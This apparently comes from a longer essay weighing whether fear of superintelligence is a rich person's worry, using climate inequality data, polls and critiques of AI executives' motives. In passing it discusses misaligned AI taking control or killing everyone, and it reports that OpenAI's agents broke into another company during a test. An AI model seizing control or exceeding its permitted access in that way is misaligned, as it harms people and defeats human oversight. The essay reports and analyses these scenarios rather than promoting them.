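- **No protection.** The poor can't buy safety from floods and heat, and the rich couldn't buy safety from a superintelligence.
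- **A stronger party.** The poor are at the mercy of people who emit greenhouse gases without considering them, and the rich would be at the mercy of a machine that didn't consider them.
- **Lost rank.** The rich would no longer be at the top, and the poor also suffer because of their place in the order.

### Whether money can buy safety

The claim about protection is the most popular of the three. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explicitly makes the half about AI. The writer argues that the very rich have always been able to pay for protection from disasters, including climate disasters, but that extinction by AI would be the first threat to billionaires "that no amount of money can solve". A superintelligence trying to kill everyone would find their bunkers or destroy the systems that supply them.

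This is plausible for the worst case. But a misaligned AI might take control without killing everyone, and nobody knows whether property would still be worth anything then. The post argues that the AI would hunt down even the last survivor, because one person might someday threaten it. That follows only if the AI thinks removing a tiny risk is worth any effort.

For climate change, there is strong evidence that money protects people. The World Inequality Lab, a research centre in Paris, compared emissions, losses and wealth in its *Climate Inequality Report 2023*:

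| Share of the world total | Poorest half | Middle 40% | Richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 12% | 40% | 48% |
| Income losses from climate change, relative to income | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Wealth | 2% | 22% | 76% |

The losses are relative to what people earn. A storm may cost the owner of a beach house more dollars than it costs a whole fishing village, but the village may lose everything it has. The emissions row also depends on how researchers assign emissions. Those who assign a factory's emissions to its owners instead of its customers get an even larger share for the rich.

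Deaths follow a similar pattern. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, reported in 2022 that over the previous decade the death rate from floods, droughts and storms was 15 times as high in highly vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable ones. The Climate Impact Lab's projections, which Gates used in his memo, also suggest richer people are much safer.

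However, "the rich" refers to different groups in the two halves of the parallel. The richest tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, including much of the middle class in Europe and North America. The people whose fear of AI Crawford had in mind are far fewer, since there are only about 3,000 billionaires. A schoolteacher in Ohio may well belong to the group that causes climate change but not to the one that supposedly fears AI.

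Some writers reply that even the very rich can't escape climate change. Pizzigati (2025), in *No, Even the Super-Rich Can’t Dodge the Climate-Change Bullet*, calls the belief that they can a harmful delusion, because people who expect to survive any catastrophe have less reason to help prevent it. He offers more evidence that the rich are trying to escape than that they will fail. Still, fires destroyed thousands of homes in January 2025 in Pacific Palisades, one of the richest parts of Los Angeles, though many of the people who lost expensive houses could afford to live elsewhere. No bunker can run forever without spare parts, medicine and workers. The reply seems right about a collapse of civilisation but much weaker about the heatwaves and failed harvests that do most of the damage now.

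The rich can use money or influence to avoid much of the harm from climate change, but not all of it. The poor can avoid little of it. Money and influence would give both groups almost no protection against a superintelligence trying to kill everyone.

The parallel is partly true, but the rich and the poor lack protection for different reasons. Protection from most climate harm exists, but the poor can't afford it. With more money, many of them could buy sturdier houses, crop insurance or air conditioning. Billionaires can't buy protection from a hostile superintelligence at any price.

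### What the shelters show

Rich people would have no reason to build shelters against superintelligence if they thought money was useless against it, and some are building shelters. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has a 1,400-acre estate in Hawaii that cost well over $250 million. Pizzigati cites Wired's finding that the underground part, which Zuckerberg calls "a little shelter", has a metal door filled with concrete. The investor Peter Thiel has sought permission to build a bunker-style compound in New Zealand for himself and two dozen guests. An American company sells a shelter with a swimming pool and bowling alley that costs just under $10 million to install in New Zealand.

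The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff once spoke to a small group of technology billionaires about how to prepare for what they called the "event", a crisis that would destroy civilisation. According to his book *Survival of the Richest*, they thought it was inevitable but that a few people could survive it.

The shelters are harder to connect to AI. Dupré, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, reports that AI has made technology billionaires more anxious. The best evidence is a remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reported in the journalist Karen Hao's book about the company. He said OpenAI would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally more intelligent than people. Dupré also quotes Sam Altman's 2016 list of emergency supplies, which included guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and potassium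 iodide. These suit an epidemic or a nuclear war, in which potassium iodide would protect the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, but most of them would be useless against a superintelligence.

Zuckerberg and Thiel are also bad examples of people who fear superintelligence. Neither is a leading voice warning of extinction, and Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement. A bunker might protect its owner from riots, war or food shortages, including ones that AI had helped to cause. So the shelters show that some very rich people expect money to protect them from many kinds of disaster, but not that they consider superintelligence an exception.

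There is slightly more evidence about how billionaires see the climate. In a survey by the bank UBS, reported in Fortune (2025), 14% of billionaires named climate change as a concern, far fewer than named tariffs (66%) or a major geopolitical conflict (63%). That fits the idea that they feel well protected. However, UBS asked about harm to markets over the next 12 months, so a billionaire who was very worried about the climate in 2050 could have left it out.

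### The same danger, ranked differently

Rich and poor people could face the same danger from AI and still disagree about how important it is. Suppose, for example, that a rich person and a poor person each have a 5% chance of dying because of AI over the next few decades. Other grave dangers, such as disease, hunger, heat and floods, give the rich person a 1% chance of an early death and the poor person a 20% chance.

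| | Rich person | Poor person |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI | 5% | 5% |
| Other grave risks | 1% | 20% |
| Total | 6% | 25% |
| AI's share of the total | 83% | 20% |

(Adding the risks overstates the totals a little, since nobody dies twice.)

The rich person ranks AI first and the poor person ranks it well behind the other dangers, though both face the same danger from it and neither is mistaken. If the rich person would also have faced a 20% risk from those other dangers without money, then money has removed 95% of that risk, which leaves AI as the largest danger remaining.

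This explains Crawford's observation better than selfishness or science fiction does, because it doesn't have to assume either. It also means that the ranking is very weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. The rich person in the example would put AI first whether its risk were 2%, 5% or 50%, because any risk above 1% is enough.

The difference in ranking becomes a practical problem when one person chooses for everybody. Suppose a donor can fund either a programme that halves the risk from AI or one that halves all the other risks. The AI programme would make everyone 2.5 percentage points safer. The alternative would make a rich person half a point safer and a poor person 10 points safer. If nine people in ten are poor, the alternative would make people about nine points safer on average. A rich donor who followed personal priorities would choose the AI programme, which does less than a third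 as much good, and might sincerely and correctly believe that it helped everyone.

Crawford and Whittaker's case is strongest here because their complaint is about who chooses and doesn't depend on what the choosers feel. But it assumes that halving the risk from AI costs as much as halving the other dangers. If the money that would halve the risk from AI could reduce the other dangers by only a tenth, the poor person would gain 2.5 points from spending it on AI safety and 2 from spending it on the rest, and would have good reason to agree with the rich donor.

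### At the mercy of someone stronger

The second explanation concerns power. Rushkoff (2025), in *Is AI the next Dumbwaiter?*, describes a conversation with the co-founder of a popular social media app, who warned Rushkoff that future AI systems might punish him for criticising them. The founder had already removed AI from his public comments and avoided the subject even in email. Rushkoff concluded that the man feared AI would treat him as the technology industry had been treating its users, whom it studied, controlled and exploited. (The writer Ted Chiang has made a similar argument, that executives project their own companies' behaviour onto AI.)

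The story concerns only one unnamed man, and he feared revenge, which plays no part in Bostrom's argument. The machine in the Riemann hypothesis example would act the same way whatever people had posted about it, so a founder who feared this kind of machine would gain nothing by deleting old comments.

The decline of horses in the United States shows how indifference can be deadly. Their number fell from 21 million in 1900 to three million in 1960, as cars and tractors replaced them. Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, uses this case to argue that power decides who loses from a new technology. Nobody hated horses, but they had no say in what happened to them once people no longer needed their labour. American men without college degrees did better than horses when industry changed, but worse than groups with more influence. Turchin attributes much of these men's stagnant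 pay to weaker unions and labour standards.

Poor people in a warming world are in a somewhat similar position. People in rich countries drive and heat their homes for their own benefit, and flooding in Bangladesh is an unintended side effect. The people harmed have few ways to make them stop. Bangladeshis can't vote in American elections, and Bangladesh buys too little from the United States to threaten it with a boycott.

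Of the three readings, this one fits both cases best, because it describes how the harm happens as well as who bears it. It explains why the poor suffer from emissions they didn't produce and why a superintelligence could be dangerous without being malicious.

The analogy is still imperfect, because the poor have more hope of influencing the people who harm them than the rich would have of influencing a misaligned superintelligence. Hundreds of millions of people cause climate change, and many of them care about its victims. Some vote for carbon taxes or pay for flood defences abroad. Campaigners can also shame a government or sue an oil company, but nobody knows whether any kind of pressure would work on a misaligned superintelligence.

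This account also does not easily explain why the rich in particular should be afraid, because a superintelligence would have just as much power over the poor. Perhaps powerlessness frightens people more when they have never experienced it, but that is a guess, and surveys by income would first have to show that richer people worry more.

### Losing a place at the top

A different explanation is that the rich fear a fall in rank. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces how people have long used intelligence to justify power. Aristotle argued that people with more reason should rule those with less, and ranked men above women and masters above slaves. European colonisers later used their supposed mental superiority to justify taking other people's land. In the early 20th century, several American psychologists who developed intelligence tests were active in the eugenics movement,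 which wanted to stop people it considered inferior from having children. One of them, Carl Brigham, used tests of American army recruits to rank races, and later admitted that the analysis was baseless.

Cave thinks a culture with this history tends to equate intelligence with dominance, which fosters fear of superintelligence. Someone who has always believed that the cleverest should rule has a special reason to be disturbed by a cleverer machine. Cave also thinks this history draws attention to the concerns of those traditionally at the top.

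Rushkoff (2022) makes a similar claim about technology billionaires in *Going Meta*. He argues that they want to rise a level above everyone else, by owning the platform other companies depend on or by uploading their minds to computers. In his view, they are "deathly afraid" of AI because it is the one thing that could rise above them.

These explanations may well partly account for the mood of the debate, but colonial history also gives people who fear superintelligence a serious argument. Cave notes that science and technology gave European powers both the means to conquer other peoples and an excuse for doing so. The conquered peoples had good reason to fear a technologically stronger group, whatever they thought about who deserved to rule. Bostrom's argument likewise requires only that a much more capable system could win. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces other roots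 of the idea of superintelligence to the 1950s and the RAND Corporation, a research institute where strategists planned for nuclear war.

Fear of losing social rank may explain professionals' worries about AI better than billionaires'. Turchin points out that AI now threatens people with advanced degrees, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that it could automate 44% of legal work. A November 2023 article in Flux asks whether AI is getting attention because "white-collar and elite livelihoods and lives" are now at risk. A lawyer whose income depends on being clever stands to lose social rank to AI, whereas a billionaire with shares in an AI company could become richer.

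Some of the clearest evidence that AI billionaires worry about their position is about voters rather than machines. In January 2026 Dario Amodei made what he called a pragmatic argument to other billionaires for supporting higher taxes on AI wealth. He warned that if they opposed a good version, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). This is a fear of what poorer people might do if AI makes the rich too rich, and it could come true without superintelligence.

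Loss of rank doesn't explain why poor people suffer from climate change, because most of them never had a high position to lose. A herder whose cattle die in a drought may end up as a casual labourer in a city, but that fall is part of the harm, not its cause. Low rank does help to explain why the poor are exposed to climate change, since it leaves them with little money and influence, but the other two readings already describe those causes.

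### Where the parallel breaks down

Climate change is already harming people, which complicates even the best version of the parallel. Researchers can count deaths in a heatwave and measure a failed harvest. Superintelligence does not exist, so it has harmed no one. A rich person who fears it may be right, but might also spend a long life worrying about something that never comes, while the poor already know their problem is real.

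The two groups also differ in how much they have contributed to the danger. The poorest half of humanity produces about an eighth of greenhouse gas emissions. Several of the richest people who have warned about superintelligence, including Altman, Amodei and Musk, run companies that are trying to build more capable AI. Their position is much closer to that of a coal magnate who fears warming than to that of a farmer in Bangladesh. They also collect the profits if all goes well, while the farmer gets only a small share of the benefits of burning coal.

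The builders usually answer that if they stopped, less careful competitors would carry on. If so, a single executive has less control over the danger than the comparison with a coal magnate suggests, but still far more than a farmer has over the climate. Executives can slow their own work, pay for safety research, or ask presidents for regulation and expect an answer. The objection also doesn't apply to every rich person who fears superintelligence, because some have never run an AI company.

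The most serious problem with treating superintelligence as a rich person's concern is that extinction would kill the poor as well. A rich family can buy air conditioning or move to higher ground and protect only itself, but nobody can buy private protection from extinction by AI. If a billionaire pays for research that stops a superintelligence from killing people, the research protects people in Malawi too, even if the billionaire acted out of self-interest and never thought about them.

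So a purely selfish fear of extinction, such as Torres describes, could lead the rich to pay for something everybody needs. In the example above, cutting the risk from AI from 5% to 4% would benefit the poor person and the rich person by one percentage point each, and the rich person might pay the whole bill. The poor person could still wish the money had gone to fighting malaria, but the donor's selfishness alone doesn't show that the poor get nothing from the gift.

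### If AI obeys its owners

The conclusion changes if the AI does exactly what its owners want. People who fear misaligned AI hope that engineers will learn to make advanced systems follow instructions reliably. If they succeed, the rich would have much less to fear from AI, but they might become a greater threat to the poor.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho illustrates the danger with a television story in which a superintelligent yogurt gradually takes control of the United States. He suggests that the yogurt, which most viewers would take to be AI, could represent the people who will own AI, and that rule by them might be little better than rule by the machines.

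The argument starts from the fact that the powerful have always needed other people. Their need for workers and soldiers gave ordinary people a way to demand schools, pensions and votes. In Carvalho's scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals let a few AI companies expand with little regulation. These companies absorb much of the economy and become part of the security state. AI and robots then replace workers and soldiers, so the owners lose their practical reason to support public education or a basic income. People also stop learning skills that machines already have, which makes them even less useful to employers. In the worst case, the owners see no reason for the rest of the population to exist.

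Carvalho presents this as a possible catastrophe, not a forecast, and compares it to what happened to indigenous societies under colonial rule. Several things would have to go wrong together. In particular, the leading companies would have to stay well ahead of cheaper competitors, and voters would have to miss their chance to stop these companies.

This reverses the parallel. The rich would gain from superintelligence and the poor would lose, so the danger from AI would be distributed much as climate harm is now, with the most powerful people causing it and the weakest bearing it. Turchin's example of horses replaced by tractors would then be a warning to ordinary people, who would be replaced by technology that the rich own.

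Suppose that in the earlier example, besides the 5% risk from misaligned AI, the poor person has a 10% chance of dying because AI's owners no longer need poor people. The poor person's risk from AI is now 15%, three times the rich person's. But AI makes up only 43% of the poor person's total risk, compared with 83% of the rich person's. The rich could therefore still worry about AI more, relative to their other problems, even though the poor were in much greater danger from it.

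In his Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives several reasons to doubt that today's rich would rule forever. The first is that AI might kill everyone, and he is surprised that more people don't consider this a deeper problem than inequality. He also thinks governments are fairly likely to step in. Voters who tolerate billionaires because the economy needs entrepreneurs might be much less generous towards immortal billionaires who do no work, and a large enough wealth tax would eventually make people equal.

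Poorer people might also become rich. Alexander imagines an economy in which investments grow a thousandfold in a year and everybody receives $50,000 from the state. Someone who invested half of that would have $25 million a year later. Trillionaires would still exist, but it would be odd to call someone with $25 million poor.

These are reasonable grounds for doubting that the outcome is inevitable, but the ones that rely on governments work better for citizens of rich democracies than for the global poor. The United States could tax its AI companies and share the money among Americans, but it would have no obligation to send $50,000 a year to people in Malawi, who can't vote in its elections. Alexander also suggests that the White House could ask companies to instruct their AI systems to obey the government over the company if the two conflict. That would protect Americans from AI executives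 as long as their government stayed democratic, but people in other countries would be subject to a foreign government instead of a foreign company.

Research that makes AI follow instructions lowers the risk that a system will pursue goals of its own, which helps everybody, but it also makes the system more useful to an owner who wants to rule. Poor people therefore have reason to want this research together with limits on what owners may do. Carvalho recommends strong competition policy and reformed political institutions. But breaking up the leading companies might leave more companies racing each other, which would worry anyone who fears misaligned AI.

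## Do wealth and motives explain who fears superintelligence?

Polls of the general public offer little support for the idea that rich people worry about superintelligence more than others do.

### Who worries

YouGov's *AI* (2026), an American poll that ended on 2 April, found that 45% of people were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In 2023, YouGov found 46% among 20,810 Americans. A fear that nearly half the country shares can't belong mainly to the rich, although someone who answers "somewhat concerned" may seldom think about it.

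YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more useful for comparing income groups. In that poll, people chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The table shows their choices beside answers about AI in general from the 2026 poll.

| Americans, by family income | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose AI as a likely cause of extinction (2025) | 15% | 16% | 21% |
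| Chose climate change (2025) | 29% | 38% | 37% |
| Chose nuclear war (2025) | 48% | 59% | 58% |
| Feel scared about advances in AI (2026) | 23% | 24% | 22% |
| Expect AI's effects on society to be positive (2026) | 24% | 34% | 44% |
| Expect AI's effects on society to be negative (2026) | 47% | 45% | 37% |

The richest group chose AI more often than the poorest, but it contained only 242 people, so its figure has a margin of error of about seven points and the gap may be chance. Richer people also chose climate change and nuclear war more often, partly because fewer of them answered "don't know". Climate change was clearly ahead of AI among both rich and poor Americans, by a similar ratio. For each person who chose AI, about 1.9 chose climate change in the poorest group and 1.8 in the richest.

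People with less money tend to be more pessimistic about AI in general. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that Americans with lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat and those with higher incomes as a benefit. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, describe a similar pattern in a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Men and better-off people were the most optimistic, while women and people with lower incomes were much more concerned about AI's harms. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people who have done well out of existing institutions trust them and see AI as part of the same system. A simpler explanation is that people with savings have less to fear from losing a job.

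Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, reviewed earlier surveys and found no consistent link between attitudes to AI and either income or education. The review in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), however, describes older, less educated and politically conservative people as more apprehensive about AI.

General unease about AI and fear of extinction also follow different patterns. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 27% of women and 19% of men were scared about advances in AI, but in its 2025 poll, nearly equal shares of women (17%) and men (16%) chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. In the 2025 poll, 21% of people under 30 chose AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 or over.

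Few people treat the danger as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% of whom thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and only about 2% both did so and thought extinction likely. In another American poll from 2026, which Gizmodo reported, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other and had passed climate change. Distant poverty is also a low priority for most people when it competes with problems closer to home. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, estimates that about 69% of American adults would rather support donations to cancer research than to global health and poverty.

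Some evidence comes from more privileged groups. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When students at Harvard put the same statement to 273 undergraduates the next year, only about 40% agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 leaders and experts from business, government and universities for its Global Risks Report 2026. They ranked harm from AI 30th among risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, with extreme weather first over the next ten. Harm from AI ranked below extreme weather even though the category includes much more than extinction, so this group evidently doesn't rank superintelligence above the climate.

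Effective altruists fit the stereotype better, but more because of their education than their wealth. The movement's own surveys find that its members are mostly young, white, male graduates, who tend to rank both AI risk and global poverty among their top priorities. Surveys of AI researchers don't compare richer and poorer respondents.

Poorer countries have put more emphasis on getting access to AI. India hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. One of the seven working groups that prepared for it covered safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, inclusion, science, economic development and wider access to AI resources. But governments' agendas are poor evidence of what their citizens fear. Also, by September the presidents of Kenya and South Africa were among the leaders asking for mandatory tests of advanced models.

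None of these figures covers the very rich, whom critics usually have in mind. The top income band in the YouGov polls starts at $100,000, which two schoolteachers can earn together. No published poll appears to have asked a representative group of billionaires about superintelligence, and UBS asked billionaires only about threats to markets over the next year. Very little polling has covered extinction from AI in the poorest countries, either. The claim that the very rich worry more therefore depends on a few people who are famous partly because journalists like to interview billionaires.

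### What a debunking argument has to show

Even if only billionaires feared superintelligence, they could still be right to fear it. A critic who wants to discredit a belief by citing facts about the people who hold it needs a debunking argument, which is an argument that the belief is unreliable because of what caused people to hold it.

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that the roof needs replacing, and the homeowner learns that the roofer earns a commission on every new roof. If the roofer would have said the same about a sound roof, the advice is worthless. But the roof may still need replacing, and the commission hardly matters if rain is coming through the bedroom ceiling.

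A debunking argument about superintelligence has to meet similar conditions. The suspicious cause must have produced the belief, and a motive alone doesn't show that it did. The cause must also be one that would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. A doctor may believe that smoking causes cancer because medical school taught it, but medical schools teach it because the evidence is good. Finally, there must be no other good grounds for the belief, like the water coming through the ceiling.

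If the argument succeeds, it cancels a piece of evidence. It doesn't usually supply evidence for the opposite view. Imagine somebody who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and then hears that the heads of AI companies are warning of one. The new estimate should be

*0.05a ÷ (0.05a + 0.95b)*

where *a* is the probability that the executives would give the warning if the danger were real, and *b* is the probability that they would give it if the danger were imaginary. If commercial motives make both probabilities 80%, the estimate stays at 5%, because the warning contains no information. If *b* is only 40%, the estimate rises to about 9.5%.

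The estimate falls below 5% only if executives are more likely to warn about an imaginary danger than a real one. Tobacco and oil companies kept quiet about harms they knew their products caused, so perhaps a company that publicly warns of extinction doesn't believe in it. But a critic would need evidence that AI executives behave this way, not just that they have a motive to exaggerate.

### The devil in their own image

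The writer Ted Chiang proposed one of the best-known psychological explanations in a 2017 BuzzFeed essay. He argued that the superintelligence in warnings by Elon Musk and others behaves much like an aggressive technology company, pursuing one goal without limit, regardless of whom it harms. Chiang concluded that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon, 2017). In his view, they found it easier to imagine a machine destroying the world than to imagine an end to capitalism, and they failed to recognise their own conduct in the machine.

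Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied in 2018 in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He classed Chiang's explanation as a diagnosis of projection, in which people attribute to others what they don't want to notice in themselves. He is very reluctant to make that diagnosis in a patient he doesn't know very well. If a woman says that her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and then be shocked to find that the husband really is abusing them.

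Alexander's main objection was that anyone can find such resemblances. He jokingly argued that physicists believe in black holes because famous physicists suck up money that universities should spend on the arts, which nobody would take as evidence about astronomy. He also compared Chiang's essay to attacking climate science by pointing out that many Hollywood celebrities worry about global warming and that some people in Hollywood behave badly.

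Alexander also thought Chiang had the history wrong. The argument was developed by Nick Bostrom at Oxford and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and who, Alexander thinks, was living in Chicago at the time. Philosophers such as David Chalmers and scientists such as Stephen Hawking took it up before the technology billionaires did. If that history is right, projection by executives can't explain where the idea came from.

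Chiang's explanation fails the first condition for a debunking argument, since a resemblance isn't evidence that the way executives run their companies makes them fear AI. The resemblance might still explain why Musk found the idea easy to believe. Bill Gates, whom Chiang also named, is an odd example because he has put far more effort into vaccines than into AI safety.

Several of Alexander's readers complained, fairly, that he had missed the point, because Chiang was mainly writing about the dangers of capitalism. Alexander agrees that companies and superintelligent systems would be similar in an important way, since both can pursue a measurable goal while ignoring most of what people value. Facebook's staff, for example, know that people enjoy spending time with their friends offline, but the company doesn't profit when they do. If Chiang is right about companies, they show how a powerful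 system can do harm that few people inside it want. That makes it somewhat easier to believe that a superintelligence could be misaligned, and companies are also the ones trying to build it.

### Money and influence over the rules

One proposed motive is money. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, set out this explanation in detail in his 2025 Noema essay, which describes talk of superintelligence as "a strategy for power".

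O'Sullivan argues that a company that claims to be building humanity's last invention can attract investors without showing steady profits. By warning that the invention could kill everyone, its leaders also present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle it. They can then use the danger as a reason to go faster, by saying that a slower pace would let a less careful rival win. Safety teams give the company a noble purpose that makes ordinary rules about working conditions or biased software look trivial.

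O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board, which had a duty to put humanity's interests first, fired Sam Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company set aside its talk of saving humanity as soon as it conflicted with making money. The episode is a good reason not to rely on a company to restrain itself.

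O'Sullivan's argument about regulation is less convincing. He thinks the warnings help companies get "minimal regulation", but he also complains that they have led governments to concentrate on the most powerful models. He notes that President Biden's executive order put its strongest obligations on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information and test results with the government. Those developers were the same companies supposedly using fear to avoid regulation.

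Another version of the theory avoids this contradiction by supposing that large companies want strict rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Some executives may well think this way, but Trippenbach and colleagues point out that the technology industry has also been funding political groups to elect American legislators who will avoid regulating AI.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answer the commercial explanation in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a piece from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies their book about superintelligence. They are willing to distrust executives, but they don't think business motives explain the warnings about extinction. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But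 they say that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, and left out extinction. They argue that he would have had good reason to mention it there if frightening people about extinction were simply good for business.

The omission can also support the cynics, because someone who changes the message for each audience isn't a reliable witness. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this but say it doesn't affect how a superintelligent machine would behave. They add that they were warning about such machines years before today's AI companies existed, and that they advised Altman and Musk against starting OpenAI and Dario Amodei against building ever larger models. The companies' wish to raise money can't have caused those early warnings.

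They have a stake in this too, since they have a book to sell and their institute depends on donors who take the danger seriously. But joining an AI company would have been a far better way to get rich.

O'Sullivan's argument justifies giving little weight to what executives say about the danger, whether they stress it or dismiss it. It is also a good reason for governments to test AI systems themselves and write their own rules. But it can't justify his further suggestion that the danger is mostly a story, because whether that is true depends on the arguments of people who never stood to profit. O'Sullivan partly acknowledges this by granting that the early theorists clarified questions about control and long-term risk, though he criticises them for relying on thought experiments.

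### Why the idea might appeal to clever people

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski suspects that intelligent people are especially likely to fall for the argument for fearing superintelligence. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk in Zagreb, he offered an "inside" and an "outside" way to judge it.

The inside view means examining the argument's steps, and Cegłowski did some of this with jokes. He argued that a very intelligent machine might be unable to manipulate people, since Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. He also argued that intelligence doesn't have to come with ambition, since the cleverest person he ever knew mostly lay around playing *World of Warcraft*.

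Taking the outside view means judging the people who make an argument instead of the argument itself. Cegłowski imagined visitors in robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Even if they can answer every objection, he argued, it is wiser to conclude that they belong to a cult, because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He thought believers in superintelligence showed similar warning signs. They expected a godlike being that would either grant immortality or destroy everyone, felt great urgency, needed money, and gained status among themselves by having outlandish ideas.

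Cegłowski was particularly worried about how the belief changes people's priorities. If trillions of future lives are at stake, no other problem seems worth a clever person's time, including malaria, war and global warming. He compared this to communism, under which officials excused present shortages by pointing to the better world they were building. He also complained that his own rich industry did nothing for poor people in California, his home state, which he said had the highest poverty rate in the country.

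There is some evidence that the argument persuades people quickly. In the March 2026 survey at Harvard, 89 people answered questions before and after about an hour of talk and discussion with Soares. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from around 50% to around 70%. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

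Cegłowski's theory predicts this, but it would also happen if the argument were good and the experts had heard it before. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was one of the two people who ran the survey. Even before the talk, the audience's median answer was ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

A more basic problem with the outside view is that its answer depends on what a person compares the believers to. Cegłowski began his talk with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and he called their concern legitimate. From the outside, they were brilliant eccentrics in a remote compound discussing the end of the world. A person could distinguish them from a cult only by taking the inside view. They did the calculations and found that the bomb wouldn't ignite the air.

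Cegłowski explained that the physicists could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has an equally good theory of how a superintelligence would behave, so no similar calculation can reassure people about AI. That is a reason to distrust confident predictions of either doom or safety.

His 2016 claim that the danger was completely inaccessible to experiment is out of date. Ten years later, researchers study how AI agents behave when they have goals and tools, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. He also joked that programmers can't build a secure webcam and so have no hope of giving a superintelligence reliable values. This supports the people he was mocking, because Yudkowsky and Soares believe something very similar and conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence.

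### Shared beliefs and a narrow field

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres attribute the fear of superintelligence to beliefs that the community shares. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL, including transhumanism (the hope of using technology to transcend human biology), effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members and ideas, inherited some of their thinking from 20th-century eugenics, and now drive the race to build AI that is generally more intelligent than people. In their view, people who promise that AI will bring paradise belong to the same tradition as those who warn that it will cause extinction.

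O'Sullivan describes a real shared history: Yudkowsky and others developed many of the main concepts on the edges of academic life, Bostrom's book made them respectable, and donors from effective altruism then paid for research groups and encouraged people to take jobs in government. This helps explain why officials were discussing superintelligence by 2023. O'Sullivan goes further and says the idea spread because a rich movement promoted it, not because experts broadly agreed.

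Yet an ideology that includes both sides can't explain why some of its members are afraid and others aren't. Among people who expect AI to transform the world, some want to build it as fast as possible and others want governments to ban it. They disagree about whether engineers can control it, and a shared interest in science fiction or large numbers doesn't settle that. The ideology's origin in eugenics is even less relevant. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, and people still use their methods because the methods work.

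The narrow make-up of the field is a better reason for caution. Cegłowski quoted Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who worried that the people building the core of AI were "a predominantly male gang of kids, mostly white". Kate Crawford thought such people overlook harms that don't affect them (see the previous section). People with similar lives may also make similar mistakes, so a long list of signatures can be weaker evidence than it looks.

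A standard formula shows how much weaker. If *n* people each give an estimate, and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, then the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)*

independent estimates. With 350 people, about the number who first signed the 2023 statement, and a correlation of 0.2, the result is about five. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for AI. But if most of the signatories had read the same books and talked to the same colleagues, their number adds much less than it would if they had reached their conclusions separately.

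Adding people from other backgrounds would make the group's judgement more reliable but wouldn't necessarily make the group less afraid. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) reports that women made up 54% of the respondents who saw AI as a big risk to society. In public polls, women and people with lower incomes are more negative about AI than the men who dominate the field. But they might give less time to extinction and more to jobs and children. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

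### Scientists with no company to protect

Financial motives explain the scientists' fears least well. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a well-paid position at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio is a professor in Montreal. Neither was selling an AI product when they signed the statement on extinction later that year.

Their warnings also threaten their own legacy, which may matter more to a scientist than money. Both are famous for the methods behind modern AI, so if they are right, their life's work may have put everyone in danger. People seldom invent reasons to regret their own achievements. This makes their warnings more credible, just as courts give more weight to a statement that harms the speaker.

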